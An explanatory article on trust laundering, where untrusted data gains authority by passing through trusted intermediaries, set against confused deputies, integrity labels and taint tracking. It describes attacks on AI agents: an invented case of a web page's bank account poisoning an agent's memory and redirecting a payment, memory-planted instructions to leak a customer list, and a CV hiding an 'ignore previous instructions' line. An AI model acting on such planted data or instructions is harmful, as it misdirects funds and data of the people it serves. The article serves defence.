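# Trust laundering: how untrusted data comes to be trusted after passing through approved intermediaries

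## Origin, trust and authority when data changes hands

Trust laundering is a computer security failure in which data from an untrusted source passes through a program, service or person that the receiver trusts, and the receiver then treats the data as if that intermediary had written it or vouched for it. It can happen wherever one program acts on data from another, and much of the recent writing on it concerns AI agents, which are language models that can browse the web, keep notes and act through other software. The terminology is not yet settled. Terms in use include "semantic laundering" (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026, *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*), "Trust Laundering Chain" (*The Misattribution Gap*, 2026) and simply "laundering" (Louck, 2026, *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*).

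### A supplier's bank account

In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent for its purchasing. In March an employee asks the agent to collect details on several suppliers, including Harlow, a maker of pipe fittings. The agent searches the web and opens a page that lists an address, a phone number and a bank account for Harlow. A stranger wrote the page, and the account is the stranger's. The agent records in a note, in its own words, that Harlow takes payment by bank transfer to that account. In late April Harlow sends a genuine invoice requesting payment to the usual account, and an employee tells the agent to pay it. The agent looks up the account in its note and sends the money to the stranger.

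The account number changes hands four times. It first passes from the web page to the agent's browsing tool. Anyone looking at the page could see its web address and that nothing on it showed who had written it. The tool returns the text with the address, so no information about the number's origin has been lost yet. The agent has an account number from a page of unknown authorship, on a site that is not Harlow's.

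The model then writes its note, which keeps the number but leaves out the address of the directory page, because the employee asked for supplier details and the page's address isn't one. The memory store adds a date and lists the agent as the author. The agent did write the note, but the record no longer shows that the number came from a web page.

In April the agent starts a new session and fetches the note. The note is stored among others that look just like it, some dictated by employees and some copied from the company's contracts. Neither the agent nor an employee reading the note could tell whether the number came from a signed contract or from a stranger. *The Misattribution Gap* describes the same situation in its model of a shared memory store, where a document that enters without a provenance label has the same standing as every legitimate document.

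Finally, the agent sends a payment order to the bank. The bank confirms that the order carries the company's credentials, but it never sees the note or the page. As far as the bank can tell, the company chose where to send its money, and the company's own ledger will show the same.

Researchers and policy analysts now discuss similar cases. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, begin with an agent that retrieves an invoice containing an attacker's account on Monday, stores the details, and is told to pay on Tuesday. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from December 2026, examines who should bear the loss when a fraudster tricks an agent into paying, and finds that regulation has not caught up.

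### Terms

The *origin* of a piece of data is the party or channel from which it first entered the system. The origin of the account number is the web page, no matter how many times the agent copies or rephrases the number.

*Provenance* is the record of that origin and of whatever has handled or changed the data since. A full record for the April payment would list the page's address, the browsing tool, the model's rewriting and the memory store, but the company's record begins with the note. A full record would show what influenced a decision, but an influence may do nothing to justify it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, points out that a false item in memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. With complete provenance, the company could have seen that a stranger's page was behind the payment, but somebody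 would still have had to decide whether such a page is a good enough reason to pay.

In security, *integrity* is the degree to which data is free from the influence of people who should have no say in it. The account number has low integrity, even if it is correct, because anyone can publish a web page. Girrens and Wang give the classical rule, which goes back to the computer scientist Kenneth Biba, that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. Systems that enforce the rule label data and rank the labels in an order known as a lattice.

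*Authority* is what a piece of data, or whoever supplied it, is allowed to cause. In March the number could cause a line to appear in a list of supplier details, and by the end of April it could determine where a payment went.

An *intermediary* is an approved program, service, model or person that receives data and passes it on, changed or unchanged. The browsing tool, the model and the memory store are all intermediaries. A *source* is a point where untrusted data enters, here the browsing tool's result. A *sink* is an operation that would do harm if untrusted data influenced it, here filling in the account field of the payment order.

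Trust laundering happens when data gains authority by passing through an intermediary, without a decision by anyone entitled to vouch for it. If a finance clerk had called Harlow on a phone number from an old contract and confirmed the account number, that account number would have gained the same authority properly. Security researchers call this deliberate step endorsement. Louck formally defines the failure as a transformation that raises an item's authority without endorsement, so nobody has consented to the increase.

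### Agents, tool calls and indirect prompt injection

An agent is a language model run in a loop, which *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes as follows. An ordinary program gives the model a text containing the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. A call to a payment tool, for example, would name the payee, the account and the amount. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and gives the whole text back to the model, repeating this until the model produces its final answer. The model interacts with outside systems, such as the web or a bank, only through this program.

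That growing text is the agent's context, and the *context window* is the maximum amount the model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The window's size is fixed, so when a conversation outgrows it, some of the text must be left out. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models behave, states that ChatGPT then cuts the history in favour of the newest and most relevant material, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see. Saved notes are one way to carry information past this limit and from one session to the next. In the invented case, the agent still had its note in April but no longer had the page.

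The context does contain some information about where text came from. In OpenAI's scheme, every message has a role, such as developer, user or tool, set by the application, not the model. For a tool message, though, the role identifies only the last intermediary the text passed through. A page fetched by the browsing tool arrives as a tool message whether it belongs to a bank or a stranger. By default, tool messages have no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information rather than follow them.

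Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that everything ends up in a single sequence of tokens, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

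### Forgery, injection and honest mistakes

Trust laundering often appears together with other failures, and it is easy to take it for one of them.

A forger lies about who wrote a message. In business email compromise, criminals typically pose as a supplier or a manager to redirect a payment. IC3, the FBI's internet crime reporting centre, puts losses at $3 billion for 2025. Choi and colleagues found a similar attack on agents, in which an attacker writes an email whose body the model mistakes for a second email from somebody the user knows. The mail service has recorded the true sender, but the model fails to detect where one message stops and the next begins.

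Data can be laundered without anyone impersonating a trusted source. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes how both products came to name Germain as the best hot dog eater among technology journalists. Their only basis was an article that Germain had made up and put on a personal website with little traffic, as the reporter explained in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. Gizmodo later found that ChatGPT and Google had stopped repeating the claim. By passing through an intermediary, the claim had gained only credibility with readers, which is a weaker kind of authority than the power to move money.

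Trust laundering does not require injected instructions either. The page about Harlow contains an address, a phone number and an account, but no instructions. Girrens and Wang make this point about payments in general: the agent can carry out exactly the steps the user intended with an attacker's account in the destination field. Injection and laundering can also occur together. In Louck's example, a web page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent rewrites this as its own note, and when a user asks about backups weeks later, it sends the list. The CV is injection without laundering, because the hidden line can work even when the prompt plainly marks the text as a candidate's CV.

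Choi and colleagues tested both kinds of attack against state-of-the-art agent defences. Attacks that relied on planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while attacks that passed off false data as trusted data succeeded in up to 50%. The data attacks used forgery, so the figures do not measure laundering, but they show that a defence can stop almost all planted instructions and still let false data through. OpenAI's rule on tool messages has a similar gap. It has the model treat instructions in those messages as information, which changes nothing for a bank account number, because that is already information. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI tells the model to consider how trustworthy a tool and a counterparty are before making a call, but leaves that judgement to the model.

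An honest error by a trusted party can cost just as much. Suppose the bookkeeper in charge of the company's supplier register mistypes a digit in Harlow's account number. The agent pays the wrong account, but nothing has been laundered, because the bookkeeper was entitled to fill in the register and the number had exactly the authority the company meant register entries to have.

Suppose instead that the web page was an accurate directory and the account really was Harlow's. The agent copies the digits correctly, the note is true, and Harlow gets its money. This is still laundering, because a number from an unknown author determined where the company's money went, and nobody entitled to make that decision did so. Because the payment went through, the company has no reason to look into it and will probably go on paying from notes. Romanchuk and Bondar likewise blame the system's design and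 argue that a better model would not fix the problem. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments, and applies to systems that accept every tool result as an observation of the world.

### Trusting a channel and trusting its content

Trusting a channel means being confident that a message came from a particular service or person and arrived unaltered, while trusting content means being confident that what the message says is reliable, or fit to act on. In an email, for example, the mail service fills in the sender field, and whoever wrote the email controls the subject and the body, as Choi and colleagues note. A correct sender field shows who wrote the message but not whether the body is true.

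In the Harlow case, every channel was trustworthy. The browsing tool returned the text that was on the page, the memory store returned what the agent had written, and the bank received an order that the company's agent had really sent. The mistake was trusting the number because it came through trustworthy channels.

Romanchuk and Bondar describe the same confusion as mistaking how information arrived for a reason to believe it. In their main example, which involves no attacker, an agent consults a "risk expert" tool that is really a second language model, and the tool answers that a task is high risk. The surrounding program records this guess as a tool result, just as it would record a reading from a database. Passing through the interface added no new observation or valid inference to support the answer. Romanchuk and Bondar propose sorting tools by the kind of evidence they provide. Databases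 and sensors supply observations of the world, sorting and filtering programs compute from observations, and language models generate statements, which should count as weak evidence whatever channel delivers them.

This would deal with the risk expert and, because a model wrote it, the note about Harlow, as long as the memory store kept the classification attached. It would help less with an agent that paid straight from the web page. A browsing tool observes the world much as a database query does, but it observes only that a page displays a certain number. Whoever wrote the page is claiming that the number belongs to Harlow.

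In Louck's design, the system must take an item's origin from the channel it arrived on and never from its content. The channel serves only as evidence of where the data came from. It is good evidence if the system authenticates it, whereas an attacker can freely choose the wording of a web page. Text from the open web therefore gets an untrusted label, and any note the agent makes from it inherits that label. Deciding what data with that label may cause is a separate step. Louck's guarantees depend on the channels being sound, because if an attacker takes over a trusted one, everything it delivers gets the wrong label. Partly for this reason, the design lets untrusted data drive a payment only when the user freshly authorises that specific payment, or when two independent trusted parties confirm the detail that matters. An internal registry and a confirmation from the bank would count as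 two such parties, but two copies of the same web page would not.

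## The confused deputy: a trusted program acting on someone else's request

A program becomes a confused deputy when a less privileged party gets it to use its own authority for that party's purposes. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In that incident, as in the Harlow payment, every check passed but the result was wrong.

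### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Users running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics for Tymshare on which language features people used, in a file called STAT in SYSX. To let it write to STAT, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its own directory.

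The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the license and opened the file. The compiler then wrote its debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Nothing had malfunctioned. Users had permission to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The operating system never checked whether the user could write to BILL, because the request to open the file came from the compiler.

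Hardy goes through the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler couldn't reject every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories. It couldn't reject everything in SYSX either, since somebody with proper access might want output there. Rejecting only BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the license. To notice the problem, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

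Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its license and the user who ran it, and could not keep them apart. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of the two to use. The compiler could then open the debugging file with the user's permissions, so a request to use BILL as that file would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other kinds of permission besides file access. Hardy came to prefer a design based on capabilities.

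### Access-control lists and capabilities

An *access-control list* is a record, kept with a resource, of who may use it and how. A *capability* is an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. A system's permissions can be drawn as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Access-control lists store this table by column and capabilities store it by row, so the two can look like the same information arranged differently.

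*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access-control lists and capabilities are not equivalent. With access-control lists, a program needs a separate way to identify a resource, usually a name. The name carries no permission, so a user with no right to access the file BILL can still type "BILL". The permission then has to come from somewhere else, and in Hardy's case it came from the compiler.

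The compiler's license is an example of *ambient authority*, authority that a program uses without selecting it. The compiler only had to name a file, and the operating system would apply whichever permission fitted. Miller and colleagues compare this to trying every key on a ring until a door opens. Without ambient authority, a program has to choose which permission to use before it tries to open a file, so its programmer can reserve each permission for one purpose.

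In Hardy's reworked design, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability to the output file instead of the file's name. The compiler would use Tymshare's capability to write statistics and the user's to write debugging output. A user without access to BILL would have no capability to BILL to pass, so the compiler would not need a list of forbidden files. Miller and colleagues consider Unix file descriptors, the handles a program receives when it opens a file, nearly equivalent to capabilities.

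### Browsers and cloud accounts

Confused deputies are still common in systems that rely on ambient authority. In *cross-site request forgery*, the deputy is a web browser. MDN's guide *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)* gives the example of a customer who has signed in to a bank. The bank's website has stored a cookie in the customer's browser, which attaches it to later requests to the bank. The customer then visits an attacker's page with a hidden form addressed to the bank, naming the attacker as recipient and 1,000 as the amount. A script submits the form as soon as the page loads. If the browser attaches the cookie, the bank accepts the request as the customer's and transfers the money.

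The usual fix is for the bank to put an unpredictable token in its forms and reject any request without it. The attacker can copy the form's fields but can't guess the token. A newer method uses the Sec-Fetch-Site header, in which the browser reports whether a request came from the same site or a different one. Willison (2026) describes replacing tokens with this header in Datasette, a tool for publishing data, after following the research behind Filippo Valsorda's *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (2025). Browsers can also withhold cookies from requests that start on other sites, but MDN recommends this only as an extra layer. One reason is that the rule treats all subdomains of a site as the same site, so a bank relying on it would have to trust all of them.

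A similar problem arises when a company gives an outside vendor access to its cloud account. *The confused deputy problem*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a customer that hires a vendor, Example Corp, to monitor its spending. The customer creates a role (a set of permissions that another account can take on temporarily), allows Example Corp's account to use it, and gives Example Corp the role's name. Another of Example Corp's customers learns or guesses that name and enters it as its own. When Example Corp uses the role, AWS allows it because Example Corp is an approved vendor, and the second customer gains access to the first customer's resources.

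The fix is an *external ID*, which ties each request to the customer who caused it. Example Corp assigns 12345 to the first customer and 67890 to the second. The first customer sets its role to accept only requests that carry 12345. When the second customer submits the first customer's role name, Example Corp sends 67890 with the request, and AWS rejects it. AWS does not treat the ID as a secret, but it requires the vendor to generate it. Alibaba Cloud's *Use ExternalId to prevent the confused deputy problem* describes the same fix.

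Vendors have often got this wrong. The security company Praetorian tested 90 of them for *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, an undated article that discusses events from 2019, and found that 37% had not implemented the ID correctly. Another 15% displayed an ID that customers apparently couldn't edit, but the vendor's server accepted a different one if the customer altered the request. Datadog (2024) later found that 2% of the roles customers had created for outside vendors did not require an external ID. Praetorian tested how vendors handled IDs, while Datadog examined how customers had set up their roles, so the figures don't show a trend.

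### Whether capabilities remove the problem

The argument that capabilities prevent attacks like the one on Hardy's compiler, as Miller and colleagues make it, has four steps:

1. In such an attack, one party names a resource and another party's authority opens it.
2. In a capability system, a party can name a resource only by presenting a capability to it.
3. Capabilities are unforgeable, so anyone who presents one already has the right to use that resource.
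4. A deputy that opens the resource with the capability it received in the request is therefore using authority that the requester already had.

This works for resources that the requester names. It also depends on the deputy using each capability for its intended purpose, since a badly written compiler could still mix up the two files. Miller and colleagues accept that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, but they claim that capabilities make it much easier to write good ones.

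Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, test how far the argument holds. They define a small programming language in which an attacker's code runs alongside more privileged code. They consider a program free of confused deputy attacks if, for every protected memory location, the attacker cannot affect the final value or could have written that value directly.

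Capabilities stop Hardy's attack in this language, but not every attack. A privileged program might copy a number from a location that the attacker can write to into one that the attacker can't. The program uses its own capability to write to the location its programmer intended, and the attacker chooses only the number. In another of their examples, the program reads a true-or-false value that the attacker controls and writes 41 or 42 depending on that value. The attacker still determines the result, even though the program copies nothing from the attacker.

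Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities are enough if privileged code never obtains a capability to a protected location, a restriction they call extremely strong. If STAT were a protected file, for example, the compiler couldn't hold the capability that Hardy wanted to give it. They do let programmers exempt code meant to act on a user's input. A compiler that charges by the size of the source code has to let users affect their bills without letting them write whatever they like in the billing file.

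The Harlow payment has the same weakness as the copying program. Suppose the company properly gives its agent a capability to pay suppliers from one bank account, and an employee tells the agent to pay a genuine invoice. The note still determines where the money goes. Replacing account numbers with capabilities to deposit money wouldn't help, because the stranger is entitled to accept deposits into their own account and could publish that capability on the web page. The amount could be wrong for the same reason. If the agent took it from a forged price list, the agent would still have every capability it needed to make the payment.

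Defenders of capabilities can reply that this is a different kind of bug. In the mailing-list thread *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked whether anybody had proved that confused deputies are impossible in a capability system. William Leslie answered that you can build one by writing a deputy that keeps its own capabilities in a table and lets clients choose from it. Leslie argued that if the deputy uses only capabilities that clients provide, the clients must already have the authority. Karp defined a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource that somebody else designated. By that definition, letting an attacker choose a number to copy does not make a program a confused deputy.

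Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, replied to Karp that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to designate things. He added that this condition is strict even in a capability system, and that many normal deputies don't meet it. Most of those deputies are not vulnerable in practice, but this argument can't prove that.

Karp's definition is reasonable, but it leaves the company with the same loss. A more practical response is to give the agent a narrower capability. Miller and colleagues describe forwarders, which are small objects that relay requests to a resource until the owner switches them off. The company could put a similar object in front of its bank account and have it relay a payment only if the amount is below a certain limit and the recipient's account is in the supplier register. This would have stopped the payment to the stranger if the register was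 reliable. If the agent had filled in the register from its own notes, the register would have contained the stranger's account number, and the check would have found a match.

The alternative is to track where data came from. Rajani and colleagues label every value according to the least trusted party that influenced it, whether through copying or a decision in the program. Code can't write a value with a low label to a protected location unless the programmer has exempted that code. They prove that this stops every confused deputy attack in their language, including the one with 41 and 42, but it also stops some harmless programs.

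Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Confusion Security*, take a similar approach to a currency exchange that runs as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. The exchange asks each customer for a payment function, which it calls to collect the customer's money. An attacker supplies the exchange's own payment function, so the exchange pays out money when it should be collecting it. In their design, the exchange labels any call through a customer's function as untrusted, and its own payment function rejects calls with that label. They consider capabilities the classic solution to confused deputies but information-flow control less prone to error.

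*Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (Gallo, 2026) proposes a broader rule, under which an action can use only the authority that all its causes share, unless someone entitled to allow more does so explicitly. The Harlow payment had two causes, the employee's instruction and the stranger's page. The page had no authority to spend the company's money, so the agent would have needed explicit approval. Gallo's proof assumes that the system's record includes every relevant cause, but the company had no record of the page.

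### Whose authority and whose data

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy as one that exercises a privilege it holds because of a request from a user who lacks that privilege. The definition concerns whose authority the deputy uses, regardless of whether the user told the truth. Trust laundering is different because it concerns whose data the receiver believes. The person requesting the action may be fully entitled to it, and the data may come from someone who requested nothing.

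*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives an example of a confused deputy. An employee asks an AI agent for everybody's salaries. The agent can read the personnel database but the employee can't, so if the agent answers, it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. This isn't laundering, because the agent knows who is asking and the salaries are correct. In the Harlow case, the employee had the right to order the payment, and the stranger never sent the agent a request. Limiting the agent to the employee's permissions would protect the salaries but wouldn't stop the payment.

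The two failures overlap. In Hardy's case, the name "BILL" gained authority by passing through the compiler, because the operating system handled it as if the compiler had chosen it. Under Rajani and colleagues' broader definition, the Harlow payment would count as a confused deputy attack, because a stranger determined the contents of a field they had no right to fill in. Identifying what would fix a failure is often more useful than naming it. Tymshare needed to check the user's permissions, whereas the company needed a good reason to believe the account number.

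Trust laundering and the confused deputy problem can also occur in a single step. Suppose a contractor can read the agent's notes but can't edit the company's supplier register, while the agent can. The contractor asks the agent to copy Harlow's details from its note into the register, and the agent does. The agent has used its own authority for someone who lacked it, and the stranger's account number now looks like an approved entry. If the agent had acted with the contractor's permissions, the edit would have failed. But an employee with permission to edit the register could make the same request without knowing about the web page, and the stranger's number would still go in. If the number had instead come from a signed contract, it would have been reliable, but the contractor would still have had no right to add it.

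## Integrity labels and taint tracking

To stop the Harlow payment, the payment software needed some sign that the account number came from a stranger's page. An *integrity label* provides that sign by recording how far the system trusts the data's origin. The system keeps the label outside the data so that whoever writes the data can't also write the label. The label is useful only if it stays with the data when it is copied or rewritten, and computer scientists worked out rules for that in the 1970s.

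### Denning's lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave the rules for keeping secrets. The model labels information and the places it can flow to. The relation A → B means that information labelled A may flow into a place labelled B. The label A ⊕ B applies to anything a program computes by combining information labelled A with information labelled B. Information flows whenever one item affects the value of another, so a paraphrase is a flow just as a copy is.

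In a military system, data may flow from unclassified up to top secret, while for integrity it may flow from trusted to untrusted. With just two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, T → U is allowed because trusted data may go anywhere, but U → T is not. Combining T with T gives T, and any combination that includes U gives U.

Denning derives this kind of rule from a demand for consistency: a system shouldn't permit in several steps what it forbids in one. Suppose that adding a trusted number to an untrusted one gave a trusted result. A program could then add a trusted zero to the stranger's account number and get the same digits back with a better label. The result must therefore be at least as restricted as each input:

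A → A ⊕ B and B → A ⊕ B

It also shouldn't be more restricted than necessary. If two values may each flow into a certain place, a program could move them both there and combine them afterwards, so the combination must be allowed in as well:

if A → C and B → C, then A ⊕ B → C

These two conditions make A ⊕ B the *join* of A and B, the least restrictive label that both may flow to. A finite set of labels forms a lattice if it has a consistent order, a lowest label and a join for every pair.

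In March, the stranger's page is labeled U and the employee's request is labeled T. The agent's note depends on both, so it gets U. In April, the agent works out the account from the employee's instruction (T) and the note (U), so the account also gets U. The company has fixed the label of the payment order's account field at T. Since U → T does not hold, the software refuses to fill in the field. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists attacker-supplied values in financial fields as a kind of attack separate from planted instructions, and this check doesn't depend on finding any instructions.

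The account field's label has to be fixed. If it could change to U, the label would be accurate, but the money would still go to the stranger. Denning distinguishes places with fixed labels from places whose labels change with their contents, and considers a system with only the changing kind impractical.

Two labels are too few for the invoice because Harlow should be able to influence the amount, but the company may not want an invoice to change the account. Denning describes a richer lattice, using medical, financial and criminal records as the example. Each label is a set, A → B holds if B contains everything in A, and the join is the union of the two sets. For integrity, the set can list everyone who might have influenced a value. The amount comes from the invoice and the employee's instruction, so its label is {Harlow, employee}. The account comes from the instruction and the note,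 so its label is {employee, stranger}. If the amount field accepts Harlow, employees and the finance clerk, the amount can be entered. An account field that accepts only employees and the clerk would reject the account because its label includes the stranger.

### Biba's rules

In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba worked out how to use such labels for integrity. In one example, almost anyone may read a database of transport routes, but almost no one should change it, because military logistics would depend on it in a national emergency. One secrecy label can't express both rules, so Biba gave data a separate integrity level. To stop someone from doing damage indirectly, through data that another program later uses, a system must know "both the ultimate source and transfer path" of the data at each access.

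Biba gave programs levels too, and proposed three policies. All three let a program write only to places at or below its own level. They differ in what happens when a program reads something below its level, as when a trusted agent opens the stranger's page.

| Policy | Opening the stranger's page | Paying a supplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Low-water mark | Allowed, but the agent drops to the page's level | Forbidden |
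| Ring | Allowed, and the agent keeps its level | Allowed |

Strict integrity comes with a proof that applies directly to trust laundering. Suppose data moves along a chain in which each program reads from one place and writes to the next. A program can't read anything below its own level and can't write to anything above it, so at every step:

level of the place written to ≤ level of the program ≤ level of the place read from

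The end of the chain therefore can't have a higher integrity level than the start, however many intermediaries there are. Biba proved the same for the low-water mark policy. Both proofs depend on somebody assigning the levels correctly, so they don't help a company that has marked the open web as trusted.

The low-water mark is awkward to use. An agent that looked up one web page could make no more payments until somebody restarted it. If the note kept its label, the new session in April would also drop to the lower level as soon as it fetched the note. The ring policy avoids this by leaving each program to check what it reads. In effect, the company's agent ran under the ring policy but did none of the checks.

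### Taint tracking in Perl

*Taint tracking* marks data from untrusted sources and copies the mark to whatever a program computes from it. The programming language Perl has this built in, as taint mode. Perl turns it on automatically when a program runs with a different user's privileges from those of the person who started it. Hardy's compiler, with its special license, was in much the same position. Taint mode works in four steps:

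1. **Source.** Perl marks command-line arguments, environment variables, all file input and the results of certain system calls as tainted.
2. **Propagation.** If an expression contains a tainted value, Perl generally taints the result. Adding a fixed ending to a tainted file name gives another tainted name. The mark belongs to the value and not the variable, as the SEI (the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University) explains in its Perl guidelines, so a variable becomes clean when the program puts a constant in it.
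3. **Sink.** Perl stops the program with an error if a tainted value reaches a command that starts a shell or changes files, directories or processes. It doesn't check text that the program merely prints.
4. **Sanitiser.** To clear the mark, the programmer compares the value with a pattern and uses the part that matched.

Perl doesn't examine whether the pattern rules anything out. Here are two patterns that a programmer could apply to an account number:

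```
/^(\d{8})$/     eight digits and nothing else
/(.+)/          any text at all
```

If the pattern matches, Perl returns the text matched by the part in brackets without a taint mark. The second pattern clears the mark from nearly anything, so data becomes trusted although nobody has checked it. According to Perl's manual, the design assumes that programmers knew what they were doing when they wrote the pattern. The manual calls this step "laundering", meaning deliberate cleaning.

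The first pattern is a good check if the program is about to start a shell, because a string of eight digits can't contain a shell command. But the stranger's account number would pass it. In a payment, the danger depends on who chose the digits, which no pattern can detect.

Data in Perl can also lose its taint without a pattern match. A hash stores values under keys, and Perl never taints the keys. If a program uses tainted account numbers as keys to add up invoices, the numbers are untainted when it reads them back. The programmer might never have thought about taint. Perl's manual describes taint mode as a guard against stupid mistakes, for people who trust themselves but not their users.

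### TaintDroid

*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) modified Android to show what phone apps did with private data, without having to trust the apps' programmers. Its sources included the GPS receiver and the address book, and its main sink was the network. The goal was confidentiality, but the tracking works the same way for integrity.

TaintDroid stores a 32-bit tag beside each variable, with one bit for each kind of private data. When an app combines two values, the result gets every bit set in either tag, which is Denning's join for sets. When an app looks up a value in a table, TaintDroid adds the tag of the index to the result. Otherwise, private text would lose its tag when an app converted it to capitals by looking up each letter in a table of untagged capitals. Apps can add tags but can't clear them, because a dishonest app would clear its own. When tagged data reaches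 the network, TaintDroid records the tag, the app and the destination.

In 2010, Enck and colleagues ran 30 popular apps this way. Fifteen sent the user's location to advertising servers, and 20 used private data suspiciously in some way. Only 20 of the original 30 apps still existed in 2012, and a similar share of them behaved suspiciously. Tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 32%, but the delay was negligible in ordinary use. The apps' developers had no reason to evade TaintDroid, so the study is better evidence about careless or greedy developers than about those who design apps to escape tracking.

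### Stored injection

A program that tags data in memory can easily lose the tags when it saves the data. The standard example in web security is stored SQL injection. In an SQL injection, a program builds a database command in the SQL language by joining its own text to text from outside, and the database runs part of the outside text as a command.

In the stored version, the database holds the outside text before a program uses it in a command. Suppose a supplier website asks for a company name, and a stranger enters one containing SQL. The website correctly sends the name separately from the command, so the database stores it without running the SQL. Weeks later, a reporting program fetches the name and joins it to the text of a new command, and the database runs the stranger's SQL.

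The website may have correctly marked the name as tainted, but the database table has a column for the name and none for the mark. The reporting program then reads the name from the company's own database. If its programmer didn't list the database as a source of tainted data, the program treats the name as untainted. The record of where Harlow's account number came from was lost in much the same way.

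The reporting program can taint everything it reads from the database, but this also taints names that the company's own clerks entered. Alternatively, the system can save the mark with the data. TaintDroid keeps one tag for each file in the file's metadata and applies it to whatever an app reads from the file. Enck and colleagues also describe Resin, a system for PHP and Python web programs that stores marks for individual bytes in files and SQL databases.

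*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) instead gives each storage location a fixed label. A program may write a value to a location only if the location's label is at least as restrictive as the value's, and anyone who reads the value from there gets it with the location's label. The value loses its earlier label, but its restrictions are never loosened. Applied to integrity, this would make the agent's whole store of notes untrusted, including details it had copied from signed contracts.

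None of these methods works outside the system that applies it. If data leaves a phone and comes back in a server's reply, TaintDroid can't recognise it. Programmers can also prevent SQL injection without taint tracking, by always sending outside text separately from the command. That separation wouldn't have stopped the Harlow payment, because an account number is already handled as data rather than as part of a command.

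### Explicit and implicit flows

So far the untrusted data has mostly moved by copying. An *explicit flow* occurs when a program copies or transforms a value and puts the result somewhere else. An *implicit flow* occurs when a value determines whether the program carries out some step, and so affects the outcome without leaving any of its content behind. This program contains both:

```
account = page.account
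method = "cheque"
if page.accepts_transfers:
    method = "transfer"
```

The first line is an explicit flow from the page to the account. The words "cheque" and "transfer" both come from the company's programmer, but the page determines which one the program uses. This is an implicit flow, as in Rajani and colleagues' example with 41 and 42.

A tracker can catch some of this by adding the condition's label to anything the program changes inside the "if". When the page accepts transfers, "transfer" gets the label U. When it doesn't, the program skips the last line and "cheque" keeps the label T, although the page caused that result too. Denning describes a short program by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton that turns this gap into a way of copying. Here `a` is an untrusted true-or-false value:

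```
b = false; c = false
if not a: c = true
if not c: b = true
```

If `a` is true, the program skips the change to `c`, which stays false and trusted. The last line then tests a trusted value, so it sets `b` to true with a trusted label. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and untrusted, so the program skips the change to `b`, which stays false and trusted. Either way, `b` ends up equal to `a` but labeled trusted. Repeating this for each binary digit would copy any number, and an eight-digit account number would take 27 rounds.

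The tracker fails because it tracks only the steps that run. Denning's solution has the compiler find every value that an "if" might change and add an instruction that updates the labels on those values whether or not the program changes them. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) surveys systems that check the whole program, including both branches, before it runs. Such a checker can also drop the condition's label after the "if", because the program reaches the next line in either case.

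Many practical tools do not track implicit flows. Perl's conditional operator (`?:`) picks one of two values depending on a condition, and a tainted condition does not taint the result. Enck and colleagues left implicit flows out of TaintDroid because tracking them through existing apps would cause too many false alarms. They acknowledge that a malicious app could use them to evade tracking.

### Noninterference

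*Noninterference* is the strict standard that covers both kinds of flow. SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, defines it between two parts of a system: one does not interfere with the other if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees. For integrity, let *t* stand for a program's trusted inputs, *u* and *u′* for any two sets of untrusted inputs, and *P* for its trusted outputs. The program has the property if, for every choice of *t*, *u* and *u′*:

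*P*(*t*, *u*) = *P*(*t*, *u′*)

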